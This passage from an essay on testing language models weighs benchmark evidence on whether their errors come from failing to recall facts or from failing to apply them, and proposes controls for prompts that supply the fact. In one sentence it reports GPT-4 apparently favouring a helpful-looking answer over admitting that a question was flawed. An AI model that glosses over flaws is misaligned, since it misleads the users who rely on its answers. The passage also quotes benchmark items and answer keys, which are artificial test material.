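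Low scores mean less when the labels are unevenly distributed. Every drug-and-dose item has the label "contradiction", so a model that tends to answer "neutral" scores near zero whatever it knows about drugs. With three labels, blind guessing would average about a third, which is better than most of the models did. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest probe scores but the highest scores on two of the four kinds of reasoning under direct prompting, at 0.33 and 0.25. This may just be because it spread its answers more evenly over the labels, and it probably did not reason better than o3.

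A cleaner test would be to ask the model whether the patient can safely stay on this dose, once with an eGFR of 25 and once with healthy kidneys, so that applying the rule changes the right answer. For the statement check, the tester would ask the model in a new conversation at what level of kidney function a patient should not take metformin. A model that passes the check but approves the dose in both versions has not used the rule, and its written reasoning may show whether it recalled the rule.

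### Two scores for one rule

Law students learn to find the issue in a case, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks for language models. Most test the interpretation of legal texts, but about a fifth are based on these steps. In a rule-recall task, a model might have to state the four requirements for certifying a class action in US federal court. In a rule-application task, it might have to explain whether the commercial code or the common law governs a contract for the sale of a bike. A legally trained grader marked the explanations. GPT-4 scored 59.2 on recall and 82.2 on the correctness of its applications.

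That does not mean GPT-4 could apply rules it didn't know, because the recall and application tasks cover different rules. The prompt for the bike contract also includes the rule, which makes it a supplied-fact condition. Guha and colleagues say that each task measures one kind of reasoning, and they leave tasks that combine several steps to future work.

Marking the explanations caught errors that marking only the conclusions would have missed. A US federal court can hear certain disputes only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. A claim for $34,000 between people from Nebraska and Washington meets the first condition but not the second, so GPT-3.5 was right that the court had no jurisdiction. But it also said that the parties did not meet the first condition because they were from different states, which reverses the rule.

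Averages over different rules can't show how often a model knows a rule and misapplies it. Even averages over the same rules may leave this open. Suppose a model can state 60 of 100 rules and correctly applies 60 of the same 100. If these are the same 60, every error involves a rule that the model could not state. If only 20 rules are in both groups, the model can state the rule behind all 40 of its errors. In general, if r is the share of rules that the model states correctly and a the share that it applies correctly, the share x that it can state but misapplies lies in the range

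max(0, r − a) ≤ x ≤ min(r, 1 − a).

If r and a are both 0.6, x can be anything from 0 to 0.4. To find x, the tester has to record the recall and application results for each rule, using the same model and settings. If the two scores come from different sets of rules, even this range does not hold.

Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* by testing recall and application within one scenario. In their pilot on the right to water, one scenario describes an informal settlement where women and children walk for hours to reach water that is often contaminated. To test recall, they ask the model to choose the rule that best applies from a list. To test application, they ask it to rank a set of rules, usually five to seven, by relevance to the scenario.

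| | Recall | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.774 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.765 | 0.240 |
| GPT-5 | 0.715 | 0.225 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.494 | 0.025 |

By the formula above, Claude Opus 4.7 must have picked the right rule and failed the ranking at least 59% of the time. But the scoring explains some of that. The ranking counts as correct only if Kendall's τ is at least 0.7, where

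τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Five rules form ten pairs, and a ranking with two pairs in the wrong order fails because its τ is only 0.6. A random ranking would pass about 4% of the time with five rules and 1.5% with seven, so Qwen's 2.5% is about what guessing would give. Picking one right rule from a list is much easier than ranking them all.

The answer key for the rankings may also be wrong to put binding treaties above non-binding guidance, because the question asks about relevance and doesn't mention legal force. A model might sensibly rank a UN committee's guidance on the right to water above the treaty article it interprets, which guarantees an adequate standard of living. The human rights experts who reviewed the questions approved 91% of the recall questions but only 63% of the application ones. Thais and colleagues say that the ranking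 task moves only slightly beyond recall, and they are working on questions that depend more on the facts of the case. The recall and application questions therefore have to concern the same rule, not just the same scenario, and the application question has to require using that rule.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a larger study, also scores two abilities on the same cases, though neither is recall of a rule. An AI judge rates how well 15 models understand 400 human rights scenarios and how well they work out what each situation permits. All 15 score lower on the second ability, by 24% on average. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores only 5% lower, so the large gaps in older studies may not hold for current models.

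### Flawed questions

A model may also have to apply what it knows to notice that a question makes no sense. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions and tested four models on 1,000 of them. They asked each question with three different prompts. The first prompt just told the model to answer. The second also told it to say if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The third asked whether the question had such a problem.

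| Flaws recognised | Told to answer | Told to answer, with hint | Asked about flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

One of the questions describes a classifier tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, with an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and a recall of 85% (the share of positive cases that are flagged). The task is to calculate the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. However, the three figures are inconsistent. With 100 cases of each kind, the stated precision and recall mean that the classifier flags 85 positives and about 9 negatives. It therefore gets about 176 of the 200 cases right, an accuracy of 88% rather than 95%. When told to answer, GPT-4 put the precision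 and recall into the F1 formula and gave 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it answered that the three figures were inconsistent.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is not the cause. That is probably right for many of the questions, but the 88.1% overstates how much GPT-4 knew. Because every test question was flawed, the comparison doesn't show how often these models would object to a sound question. One-sided scoring of the car-wash scenarios has the same limitation.

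A model can also detect a flaw for the wrong reason. One garbled question asks about the uses of synclines, which it describes as folded rock layers "where geologists look for oil". Oil typically collects in anticlines, which fold the other way. When asked about flaws, GPT-4 said the question was ungrammatical and incoherent but did not mention this error. When told to answer, it said that synclines often form oil reservoirs. Finding a flaw in this question is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 knew where oil typically collects.

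Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 found the flaw in a question when asked but ignored it when answering the question. In about 35% of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense. For example, when answering a question about enthalpy in metalworking, GPT-4 explained enthalpy but didn't correct the question's false premise that quenching is the same as tempering. In about 12%, it seemed to favor a helpful-looking reply over admitting that the question was flawed.

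These patterns in the replies do not establish the cause. GPT-4 may not have recalled the difference between quenching and tempering while writing about enthalpy, which would be a recall failure in context. Or it may have detected the mistake but not mentioned it because the instruction was to answer. Even when the hint explicitly allowed it to object, it recognised only 48.6% of the flaws, so a tendency to answer without objecting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

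A tester can separate some of these possibilities by pairing each flawed question with a repaired version, such as the F1 question with an accuracy of 88%, and asking the model both under all three instructions. For the statement check, the tester would then ask for the fact behind the flaw without mentioning that anything is wrong. For the quenching question, the tester could ask, "What is the difference between quenching and tempering?"

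## Supplying the fact in the prompt

Suppose a model wrongly answers that the cook in the hut can follow the recipe that calls for water at 95 °C. For the supplied-fact condition, the tester opens a new conversation, adds the sentence "Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres" and repeats the question.

If the model now answers no, it can apply the fact when given it, so earlier it either didn't know the fact or didn't recall it. The statement check then distinguishes a recall failure in context from a missing fact or a recall failure on request. If the model still answers yes with the sentence in the prompt, that is an application failure, regardless of the statement check's result.

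The added sentence should give the fact in the same form as the statement check. "Water in the hut cannot reach 95 °C" would also correct the answer, but it states the result of the comparison the model was supposed to make. Adding a whole source document has a similar problem. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models for lists of three to ten facts, such as the awards for which a film's stunts were nominated. Without extra thinking, the best model scored below 37%, and every model did much better with the source Wikipedia page in the prompt. But the page contains the list, so the models only had to pick out the right rows. The gain doesn't show whether the models had stored the facts or could have used them to solve a problem.

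### What else the added sentence does

A correct answer after the sentence about boiling is added is harder to interpret than it looks, because the sentence does more than supply a fact. It also shows that boiling points are relevant and narrows the search for a solution, since the model no longer has to consider other factors, such as the stove or the pot.

A model that passed the statement check already knows the fact, so a rescue has to come from the signal that the fact is relevant or from the narrower search. A rescue by the signal is consistent with a recall failure, because a model that fails to recall a fact in context lacks that signal. But a narrower search can also repair bad reasoning, which makes an application failure look like a recall failure. Suppose the model wrote in its first attempt that water boils at 90 °C in the hut, but then discussed the power of the stove, lost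 track and answered yes, which is an application failure. With the boiling point at the top of the prompt, the model might go straight to the comparison and get it right, and a tester who looked only at the two answers would record a recall failure. The tester should therefore check whether the fact appears in the original working before interpreting a rescue. The problem is worse in science questions with many steps, where choosing the relevant principles can be most of the work.

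Adding text to the prompt can also change how much a model thinks. *IRB* (2026) tested models on factual questions with and without retrieved documents, and all the models produced less thinking when they had the documents. The amount of thinking may therefore differ between prompts with and without the fact, so the tester should record the length of the thinking in both conditions.

If the model still answers wrongly after being given the fact, there is also more than one possible explanation. The question may need a second fact that the tester did not supply, as when a model is told that John Lennon performed *Imagine* but still has to recall who his wife was. The model may also rely on what it learned in training rather than on the prompt.

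### Facts from a stronger model's reasoning

The largest set of results on supplied facts comes from *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, whose method is called KRUX. A strong model, DeepSeek-R1, solves a science question and then rewrites each piece of knowledge in its reasoning as a general statement that leaves out the question's details. The researchers put these statements in front of the question in five random orders and average the results.

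The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions they had trained further on worked reasoning in maths, science or both. One test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options.

| Accuracy on GPQA | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| With statements from the model's own reasoning | 34.2% | 29.1% |
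| With statements from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| After training on maths and science reasoning | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| After that training, with DeepSeek-R1's statements | 54.5% | 54.7% |

Adding a model's own statements to the prompt made almost no difference, so the gain from R1's statements did not come merely from adding sentences of this kind. R1's statements helped the original models more than the extra training did, and they also helped the trained models. The researchers conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge from the parameters is a critical bottleneck in scientific reasoning.

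If the statements gave away answers, less of the gain reflects knowledge. The researchers inspected statements from 300 pieces of reasoning and found none that exposed the final answer. They also argue that if the extraction step had added hints, the models' scores would have changed when the models received statements from their own reasoning. This comparison checks the extraction step but not the statements from R1. Qwen's own reasoning leads to the wrong answer on about two thirds of GPQA questions. If its statements gave away its conclusions, they would mostly point Qwen back to the answers it had already chosen, and its score would stay the same. R1 is a much better solver, so leaks from its reasoning would more often point to the right answer.

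One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The question describes a gene therapy and asks which of four things it does not involve: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. One statement extracted from Qwen's reasoning is that the process "does not involve R-loops", which answers the question. R1's statements are more general, but they include that R-loops are not directly involved in splicing and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to exon skipping, the mechanism of the therapy. With these, a model that understands little else can guess between two options instead of four. If half of the GPQA questions came with statements like these, a guessing model would gain 12.5 percentage points, about as much as Qwen gained.

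In a further check on another test, MMLU-Pro, the researchers mixed each question's statements with those from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain over its own statements fell from 9.8 to 5.9 points, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. The researchers take the remaining gain as evidence that the statements carry general knowledge rather than steps towards one answer. But the mixed list still contains all of the question's own statements, including any that leak such steps. The check is more useful for measuring how much it helps to have the relevant statements picked out. When the models had to find them themselves, they lost between a fifth and two fifths of the benefit, although the added statements may have caused some of that loss by distracting them.

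The gain also depends on which model extracts the statements from the reasoning. When a different model, Qwen3, extracted them, the original Qwen gained 8.5 points on GPQA instead of 13.

### Did the weaker model already know the statements?

R1 is far larger than the models under test, so its statements may contain facts that those models had never stored. To separate missing facts from recall failures, the researchers compared the original Qwen with the version they had trained only on maths. The maths-trained version scored 39.5% on GPQA, and the original scored 35.3%. Either the maths training had added useful facts or it had made the model better at recalling facts it already had.

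Researchers extracted statements from the maths-trained model's reasoning on GPQA and had a model turn each one into a multiple-choice question with one right answer and four to six wrong ones. The original Qwen answered 72.3% of these correctly, and the maths-trained version answered 73.0%. The two versions of Llama were also close, at 70.9% and 68.9%, so the training did not seem to have added facts. The original model was nevertheless more accurate when given the maths-trained model's statements than when given its own.

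| Accuracy of the original model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own statements | 34.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, maths-trained model's statements | 36.9% | 63.7% |
| Llama, own statements | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama, maths-trained model's statements | 29.7% | 53.9% |

The gains on MMLU-Pro are clear. On GPQA, Llama's gain is well within the variation between random orders of the statements, and Qwen's is not much larger than that variation. The researchers conclude that training on reasoning helps a model recall knowledge already in its parameters.

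These are recall failures in context if the original model knew the statements but failed to produce them. But 72.3% and 73.0% are averages, and the two models need not know the same statements. The share that only the maths-trained version knows could be between 0.7% and 27.7%, by the formula for rules that a model can state but not apply. Even if the two models know nearly the same ones, the original fails on more than a quarter of all statements. The maths-trained model produced seven statements for the gene therapy question. If the original model has a 72.3% chance of knowing each one, independently of the rest, it knows all seven only about 10% of the time. Most lists of that length would then include a statement that the original model could not recognise, and that statement may have been the one that helped.

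The quiz has two further weaknesses. Because it is multiple choice, a model can pass without being able to state the facts. And since the maths-trained model gets about 60% of GPQA wrong, some of its statements are probably false, and the quiz marks a model wrong for rejecting those. A stricter version would ask the original model an open question about every statement and keep only the problems for which it knew them all. If the maths-trained model's statements still helped on those problems, missing facts could not be the reason. The statements might instead help by narrowing the search, which the researchers acknowledge may inflate their estimates of the benefit from recall.

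The paper also holds a model's knowledge fixed by varying only how much it thinks. The researchers combined 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks into a suite called SciReas. They then selected 1,260 that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little thinking and right with a lot. The parameters are the same in both settings, so the researchers attribute the failures to reasoning. They read a sample of 80 and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Some of the selected answers will have changed by chance, but not all, because a third model, GPT-5, gained 12.2 points from more thinking on the selected questions and only 3.0 on the whole suite. These results don't show that the models had recalled the facts they needed when they failed. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also helps models recall facts, so the failures may include recall failures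 that more thinking fixed.

### Adding a formula to a finance problem

Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FinEval-KR*, supplied information in stages. They wrote 200 finance problems that each need a single formula. In one, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a fund at the beginning of 2022, and by 7 April 2025 it has grown to 67,000 yuan. The problem also mentions a price-earnings ratio, a dividend yield and a measure of market risk, none of which matter. The model has to find the compound annual growth rate,

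growth rate = (final value / initial value)^(1 / years) − 1.

The researchers first gave the problem alone, then added the relevant variables and their values, and then added the formula. When they withheld any of this information, they replaced it with the same amount of irrelevant text.

| Right answers | Problem alone | Values added | Values and formula added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
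| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

More than half of each model's gain came from adding the values, most of which were already in the problem. Listing them mainly removes the work of deciding which numbers matter and doesn't supply knowledge about finance. This counts against Dou and colleagues' conclusion that a lack of knowledge is often the root cause of failure. The formula accounts for 13.5 points of Qwen's gain and 12 points of GPT-4o's, but this split is uncertain because a list that gives an initial value, a final value and a number of years already hints at the formula. The values alone may therefore have prompted some of the recall.

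Supplying values can also settle an ambiguity in the problem. The list for the fund gives the number of years as 3.0, which leads to a growth rate of about 10.2%. But the period from the beginning of January 2022 to 7 April 2025 is nearly 3.3 years, which gives about 9.4%. A model that counted the extra months would be marked wrong until the researchers told it to use three years, and its correct answer after that would not be evidence of what it did or didn't know before.

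GPT-4o still got 7.5% of the problems wrong, and Qwen 14.1%, when the prompt contained both the values and the formula. Unless the answer key is wrong, these are application failures, because the models only had to substitute the numbers and calculate.

Dou and colleagues built a larger test on the same principle, with 9,782 questions generated from finance textbooks. When a model gets a question wrong, a judge model identifies the first wrong step and writes down the knowledge that seems to be missing. The tested model then tries again with that knowledge in the prompt. If it succeeds, or if its first mistake now comes at a later step, the error counts as a knowledge error. If it fails at the same step, the error counts as a reasoning error. The reasoning score leaves out the knowledge errors:

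reasoning score = right answers / (all questions − knowledge errors).

GPT-4o got 68.5% of the questions right and had a reasoning score of 0.807, so about 15% of all its answers were knowledge errors and 16% were reasoning errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shares are about 5% and 7%.

The measured share of knowledge errors is probably too high, because the judge writes the supplied text after seeing the mistake. In one example, a model used an annual interest rate of 6% to calculate a monthly payment. The judge's note explained that the calculation needs the monthly rate, which corrected the mistake as well as supplying a fact. A model that had learned the rule but didn't use it would recover just as well with this note as one that had never learned it, so both mistakes would count as knowledge errors. Financial experts found 93% of the judge's attributions correct, but they used the same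 criteria, so their review can't separate these cases either.

### When the supplied fact contradicts the model's memory

A supplied fact may disagree with what the model learned in training. For example, a model trained before Keir Starmer took office may answer a question asked in late 2025 about where the British prime minister's spouse was born as if it were about Rishi Sunak's wife. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reason with such updates. They wrote 500 questions about chains of facts from Wikidata, 500 about programming with external code libraries, and 500 about maths. They asked the model ten times for each fact that a question required, and counted the fact as known if the model's most common answer was right. They then supplied only the facts that the model did not know.

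| Right answers, before → after supplying unknown facts | Wikidata chains | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.1% → 90.9% | 24.3% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 57.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% → 93.7% | 48.0% → 49.2% | 94.0% → 98.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% → 34.0% | 29.3% → 27.1% | 40.4% → 40.2% |

Supplying the facts fixed most of the failures on the Wikidata questions for Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini but hardly any for Llama. Even with the unknown facts in the prompt, Llama's reasoning was consistent with all the required facts on only 13% of these questions, compared with 87% for Qwen. Qwen is much smaller, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama may give more weight to its own memory, or it may not work well with this form of prompt.

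The study can't show that disagreement with memory was the cause, because Feng and colleagues treat every unknown fact as a conflict, and a model can fail to name the prime minister without having a different name stored. They also report that supplying facts can make models worse. When a model received only the facts for the question at hand and no instruction to think longer, the declines were small and within the margins of error. Adding facts from other questions caused larger declines. With the unknown facts from all 500 Wikidata questions in the prompt, the share of questions that Qwen-3 1.7B answered correctly with sound reasoning fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. Turning on thinking did not reliably help, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3 1.7B on these questions from 90.9% to 51.2% when the prompt contained only the relevant facts.

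Some models included the facts in their working and still failed. On the programming questions, OpenAI's o4-mini used every required function properly in 77.0% of its programs, but only 40.6% of its programs did so and also passed the tests. The 36.4% that used the functions properly but failed the tests look like application failures, though the mistake may have been elsewhere, since knowing how to call a function is a small part of writing a program.

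A model can also answer correctly without using the supplied fact. Llama answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly when given the facts it didn't know, but only 13.1% both correctly and with reasoning consistent with all the facts. A model that starts from a former president can still give the right birthplace for the current president's spouse if both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. If an answer becomes correct once the fact is supplied, a tester should check that the model used the fact. When a model ignores the fact, a follow-up question such as "According to the note above, who is the prime minister?" tests whether it can at least read the fact from the prompt.

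### Controls to run

Before adding the fact to the prompt, the tester should choose questions that the model gets wrong on most of several tries, because whatever the tester adds will seem to fix a one-off miss. The following controls help explain why the model answers correctly when the prompt includes the fact.

| Control | In the hut case | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Ask again with nothing added | How often the answer changes by chance |
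| Irrelevant fact of equal length | Add "The hut has twelve beds and a red front door" | The effect of any extra sentence |
| Related but unneeded fact | Add "Bread dough rises faster at 3,000 metres" | The effect of a hint that altitude matters |
| Leak check | Look for wording such as "too cool for this recipe" | Whether the added sentence does the reasoning |
| Questions already answered correctly | Add the boiling point to the version with water at 85 °C | Whether the fact spoils right answers |

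The rerun can be quick. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of misleading context, repeated its questions without context and got the same answer for all 5,754 combinations of question and model. Changes between its conditions were therefore not due to chance. Answers will vary more when models sample them at random. Dou and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1 and had no rerun control, so a second attempt that succeeds by luck counts as evidence of missing knowledge.

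An irrelevant fact used as a control needs to be ordinary text. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added about 4,000 tokens of filler to multiple-choice questions for a small Qwen model. Neutral prose lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, but blank space lowered it to 36.0%. The length of a single sentence should matter little, but the control becomes essential when the tester supplies whole documents. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports drops of up to 20% for a Llama model with 30,000 tokens of blank space, although the results for some larger models were mixed. The tester should also compare answers question by question, because according to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers flip when irrelevant context is added.

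Giving the model only related facts shows whether a reminder of the subject is enough for it to recall the needed fact. If the sentence about bread dough makes the model mention the boiling point and answer correctly, the model supplied that fact itself, which is strong evidence of a recall failure in context. Giving the model related facts along with the needed one, as in the KRUX test on MMLU-Pro, makes it work out which fact matters.

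The leak check can start with a search for the answer in the supplied text. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* screened its hints this way and flagged four, all harmless. But this search would miss sentences that rule out wrong answers, so with multiple-choice questions, someone should also read the statements and mark which options they eliminate.

Adding the fact to the prompt can make a model miss questions it already gets right, and an average over all questions can hide these losses. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, split questions by whether a model could answer them alone, then added a passage containing the answer. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had missed, but failed 41.6% of those it had answered correctly. Across all questions, that is a gain of 11.9 points and a loss of 7.7, for a net gain of 4.2.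 The losses may be overstated, because answers had to match exactly and the passages only had to contain the words of the answer, not support it. In the hut example, a model that starts rejecting the 85 °C recipe once it reads the boiling point is treating the fact as a warning and not comparing the temperatures.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions of this kind wrong even though it passes the statement check for each one. Rerunning the questions unchanged corrects 8 of them. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt corrects 9, adding a related fact corrects 22, and adding the needed fact corrects 70. Chance and extra text account for about 9 of the 70. For roughly another 13, the related fact was enough of a hint for the model to recall the needed fact itself. The other 48 or so needed the fact in the prompt. These are probably also failures to recall the fact in context, provided that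 the fact was absent from the original working and the added sentence did not give away the answer. The 30 that stayed wrong are candidates for application failure, once the tester has ruled out a second missing fact and a faulty answer key.

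## Asking the model to recall the fact first

Unlike the supplied-fact condition, the recall-first condition tests whether the model can recall the fact without being given it. The tester poses the hut problem in a new conversation and adds, "Before answering, write down the facts that matter here." If the model lists the boiling point and then answers that the cook can't follow the recipe, it was able to recall the fact once the prompt asked for relevant facts.

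Two similar procedures test something else. In the first, the tester asks for the boiling point and then poses the hut problem in the same conversation. The first question reveals which fact matters, so this amounts to a supplied-fact condition, as with the egg problem, though the fact is in the model's own words. In the second, the tester turns thinking on but gives no instruction about facts. The model may then recall the boiling point or think only about the stove.

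| Procedure | Who chooses the fact | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied-fact condition | Tester | Tester |
| Asking for the boiling point, then posing the problem | Tester | Model |
| Recall-first condition | Model | Model |
| Free thinking | Model, if it looks for facts at all | Model |

Suppose the model solves the hut problem after the question about boiling points, but in the recall-first condition it lists the size of the pan and the power of the stove and gets the problem wrong. The model can state and apply the fact, but it doesn't identify it as relevant to the problem, which is a recall failure in context.

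A recall instruction can reveal more than the tester intends. In one prompt, Wu and colleagues warn the model that the task may contain an impossible premise and ask it to judge that first. A model that does better with this prompt has had a hint about what kind of fact to look for. Jang and colleagues found that solved examples can keep a model from using a formula it knows. In one of their prompts, they name the right equation before the examples, which identifies the formula without stating it. In another, the model has to state a formula before it sees any examples, so it must choose the formula itself.

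### Early recall prompts

Researchers first used recall prompts to raise scores, not to diagnose errors. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021), Liu, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write up to 20 statements about a question, guided by handwritten examples. A second model, T5, then answered the question once with each statement, and the answer with the highest confidence was chosen. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the handwritten example said that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird, leaving the answering model to draw the conclusion.

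Statements written by GPT-3 raised T5's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 44.9% to 55.0%. On the development questions, the statements raised accuracy by 10.2 points, but sentences GPT-3 wrote by simply continuing the question's text raised it by 7.7 points. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on asking for knowledge. Because GPT-3 wrote the statements and T5 answered the questions, some statements may also have contained facts that T5 had never stored.

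Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had the same model recite a passage from memory and then answer from it. They compare this to a student who has never read that the tenth decimal of π is 5 but can recite 3.1415926535 and count. On questions that people had typed into Google, Google's PaLM 62B got 28.7% exactly right with recitation and 25.8% when answering directly, but only the recited answers were chosen by a vote over 20 attempts. The comparison is fairer on questions that combine several facts, where ordinary step-by-step answers also got 20 attempts. PaLM scored 26.5% on these with recitation and 23.7% with ordinary steps.

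Step-back prompting has the model recall principles instead of passages. Before solving a physics problem, the model answers a question about which principles the problem involves. For example, if the temperature of a gas doubles while its volume grows eightfold, a model that first writes down the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, can work out that the pressure falls to a quarter of its original value. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2L from 66.4% to 73.2% on high-school physics and from 70.9% to 81.8% on chemistry. GPT-4 did only slightly better with step-back prompting than with thinking step by step, scoring 84.5% against 82.9% in physics and 85.6% against 85.3% in chemistry.

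Zheng and colleagues also examined PaLM-2L's remaining physics errors. More than 90% occurred after the model had written down the principles, and few came from wrong or incomplete principles. Many of these later errors are probably application failures, but some occurred because the model got another fact wrong.

A higher score after a recall instruction is not enough to show that the model recalled anything useful. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) describes a prompt that has a model recall three relevant problems and their solutions before it solves a new one. *Relevant or Random* (2024) asked the model for random problems instead, and on certain tasks these helped at least as much as relevant ones.

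### Physics formulas outside their valid range

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, tested a recall-first prompt on problems where a familiar formula stops working. They collected 72 cases from atmospheric and environmental science in which a standard formula holds under some conditions and a different one has to replace it under others. One case is the radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, the extra energy that the gas traps in watts per square metre. For a concentration of C parts per million, starting from 280, the two formulas are

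standard: 5.35 × (C − 280) / 280

replacement: 5.35 × ln(C / 280).

At 285 parts per million, the standard formula and the replacement agree to within 1%. At 560, double the starting value, the standard formula gives 5.35, while the replacement gives the correct 3.71.

Each case comes in four closely matched versions. The first stays inside the standard formula's valid range, and the second moves a single quantity outside it. The third and fourth repeat the second with one added sentence. In the third, that sentence states the right formula, and in the fourth, it only warns that the standard one fails. Every version includes all the quantities that the replacement formula needs. The models write a short program for each problem, and the researchers run it and compare the result with the correct value.

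The main test covered nine open-weight models of up to 31 billion parameters, seven of them with thinking both off and on, for 16 configurations. Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the valid range than inside it. Among larger models, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 28 points and GPT-5.5 lost 12, both with thinking off. In the open-weight models, 32% to 69% of the wrong answers outside the range were within 2% of the standard formula's value, so the models had probably used that formula. Stating the right formula closed most of the gap, but the warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points.

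Ran and colleagues told two models to recall the relevant formulas before solving. On cases outside the valid range, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B (95% interval −5.2 to 8.1) and by 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B (4.9 to 18.4). Only the gain for Qwen3.5-9B is clearly above zero, but the intervals overlap, so the two models may not differ. Stating the formula raised accuracy much more, by at least about 25 points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for Qwen3.5-9B on a similar set of cases, according to the paper's figures.

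Part of the 11.3 points may come from a hint, since an instruction to recall formulas could suggest that the obvious one is wrong. Ran and colleagues tested a prompt that gave only such a hint, but they don't report in the text of the paper how it compared with the recall instruction. They also don't report there whether the recall instruction changed accuracy inside the valid range, where a model that had become less inclined to use standard formulas would start making new mistakes.

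A further experiment separates having a formula from choosing it. On 17 of the cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 23% of the problems outside the range right without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas in the prompt, including the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. Its score was 43 points lower when it had to choose the formula from the handbook, which shows why asking for relevant formulas may help so little. Some of that gap may be due to distraction from the other 59 formulas. The 97% can't be compared directly with the recall-first gains because DeepSeek wasn't included in that test.

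### Calling a formula invalid and using it anyway

Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek, alongside each problem, whether the standard formula was valid. It answered no for 32% of the problems outside the range and 6% of those inside, so its answers carried some information. But its wrong solutions to problems outside the range matched the standard formula's value about equally often whether it had answered that the formula was invalid (53%) or valid (52%).

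A model may state that the linear formula fails for a doubling of carbon dioxide and then apply it anyway. This looks like an application failure, but it can happen because the model lacks a second fact the problem requires, which is that the correct formula is logarithmic. Without that fact, the model has nothing to replace the linear formula with.

We don't know whether the models had the second fact, the formula for the forcing after a large change in concentration, because the study didn't include a statement check that asked them for it in a new conversation. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a model lacks a formula or just can't retrieve it while solving a problem. The small gains from recalling first therefore have at least two possible explanations. The models may have had the right formula but chosen another, or they may not have had it at all.

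The researchers drew 1,280 answers per case from each of several small models on problems outside the valid range. Qwen3-8B never got a right answer in 14 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B never did in five. Qwen3.5-9B may have stored more of the formulas, which could explain why it gained more from the recall instruction. But neither model ever solved the carbon dioxide problem, although the logarithmic formula is standard in climate science and both may well be able to state it. Asking the models to state the formulas for these cases would take a few minutes and would show which failures are recall failures.

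Free thinking helped the large models much more than the recall instruction helped the small ones. On 46 textbook problems that the researchers had altered so that the usual method fails, DeepSeek scored 56.5% with thinking off and 97.1% with it on. Its parameters were the same in both runs, so it must have stored or been able to derive nearly everything these problems require. But thinking also raised its score on the original problems from 69.6% to 91.3%, so about half of the improvement on the altered problems may come from generally better work rather than from noticing that the usual method fails.

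### What thinking does besides finding the fact

Thinking can improve recall even when the text the model writes while thinking contains nothing relevant. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers many stored facts that models fail to recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens in *Thinking to Recall*. They used two sets of 1,000 direct questions, nearly all about single facts, so their results concern recall when the model is asked for the fact. Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with thinking on or off.

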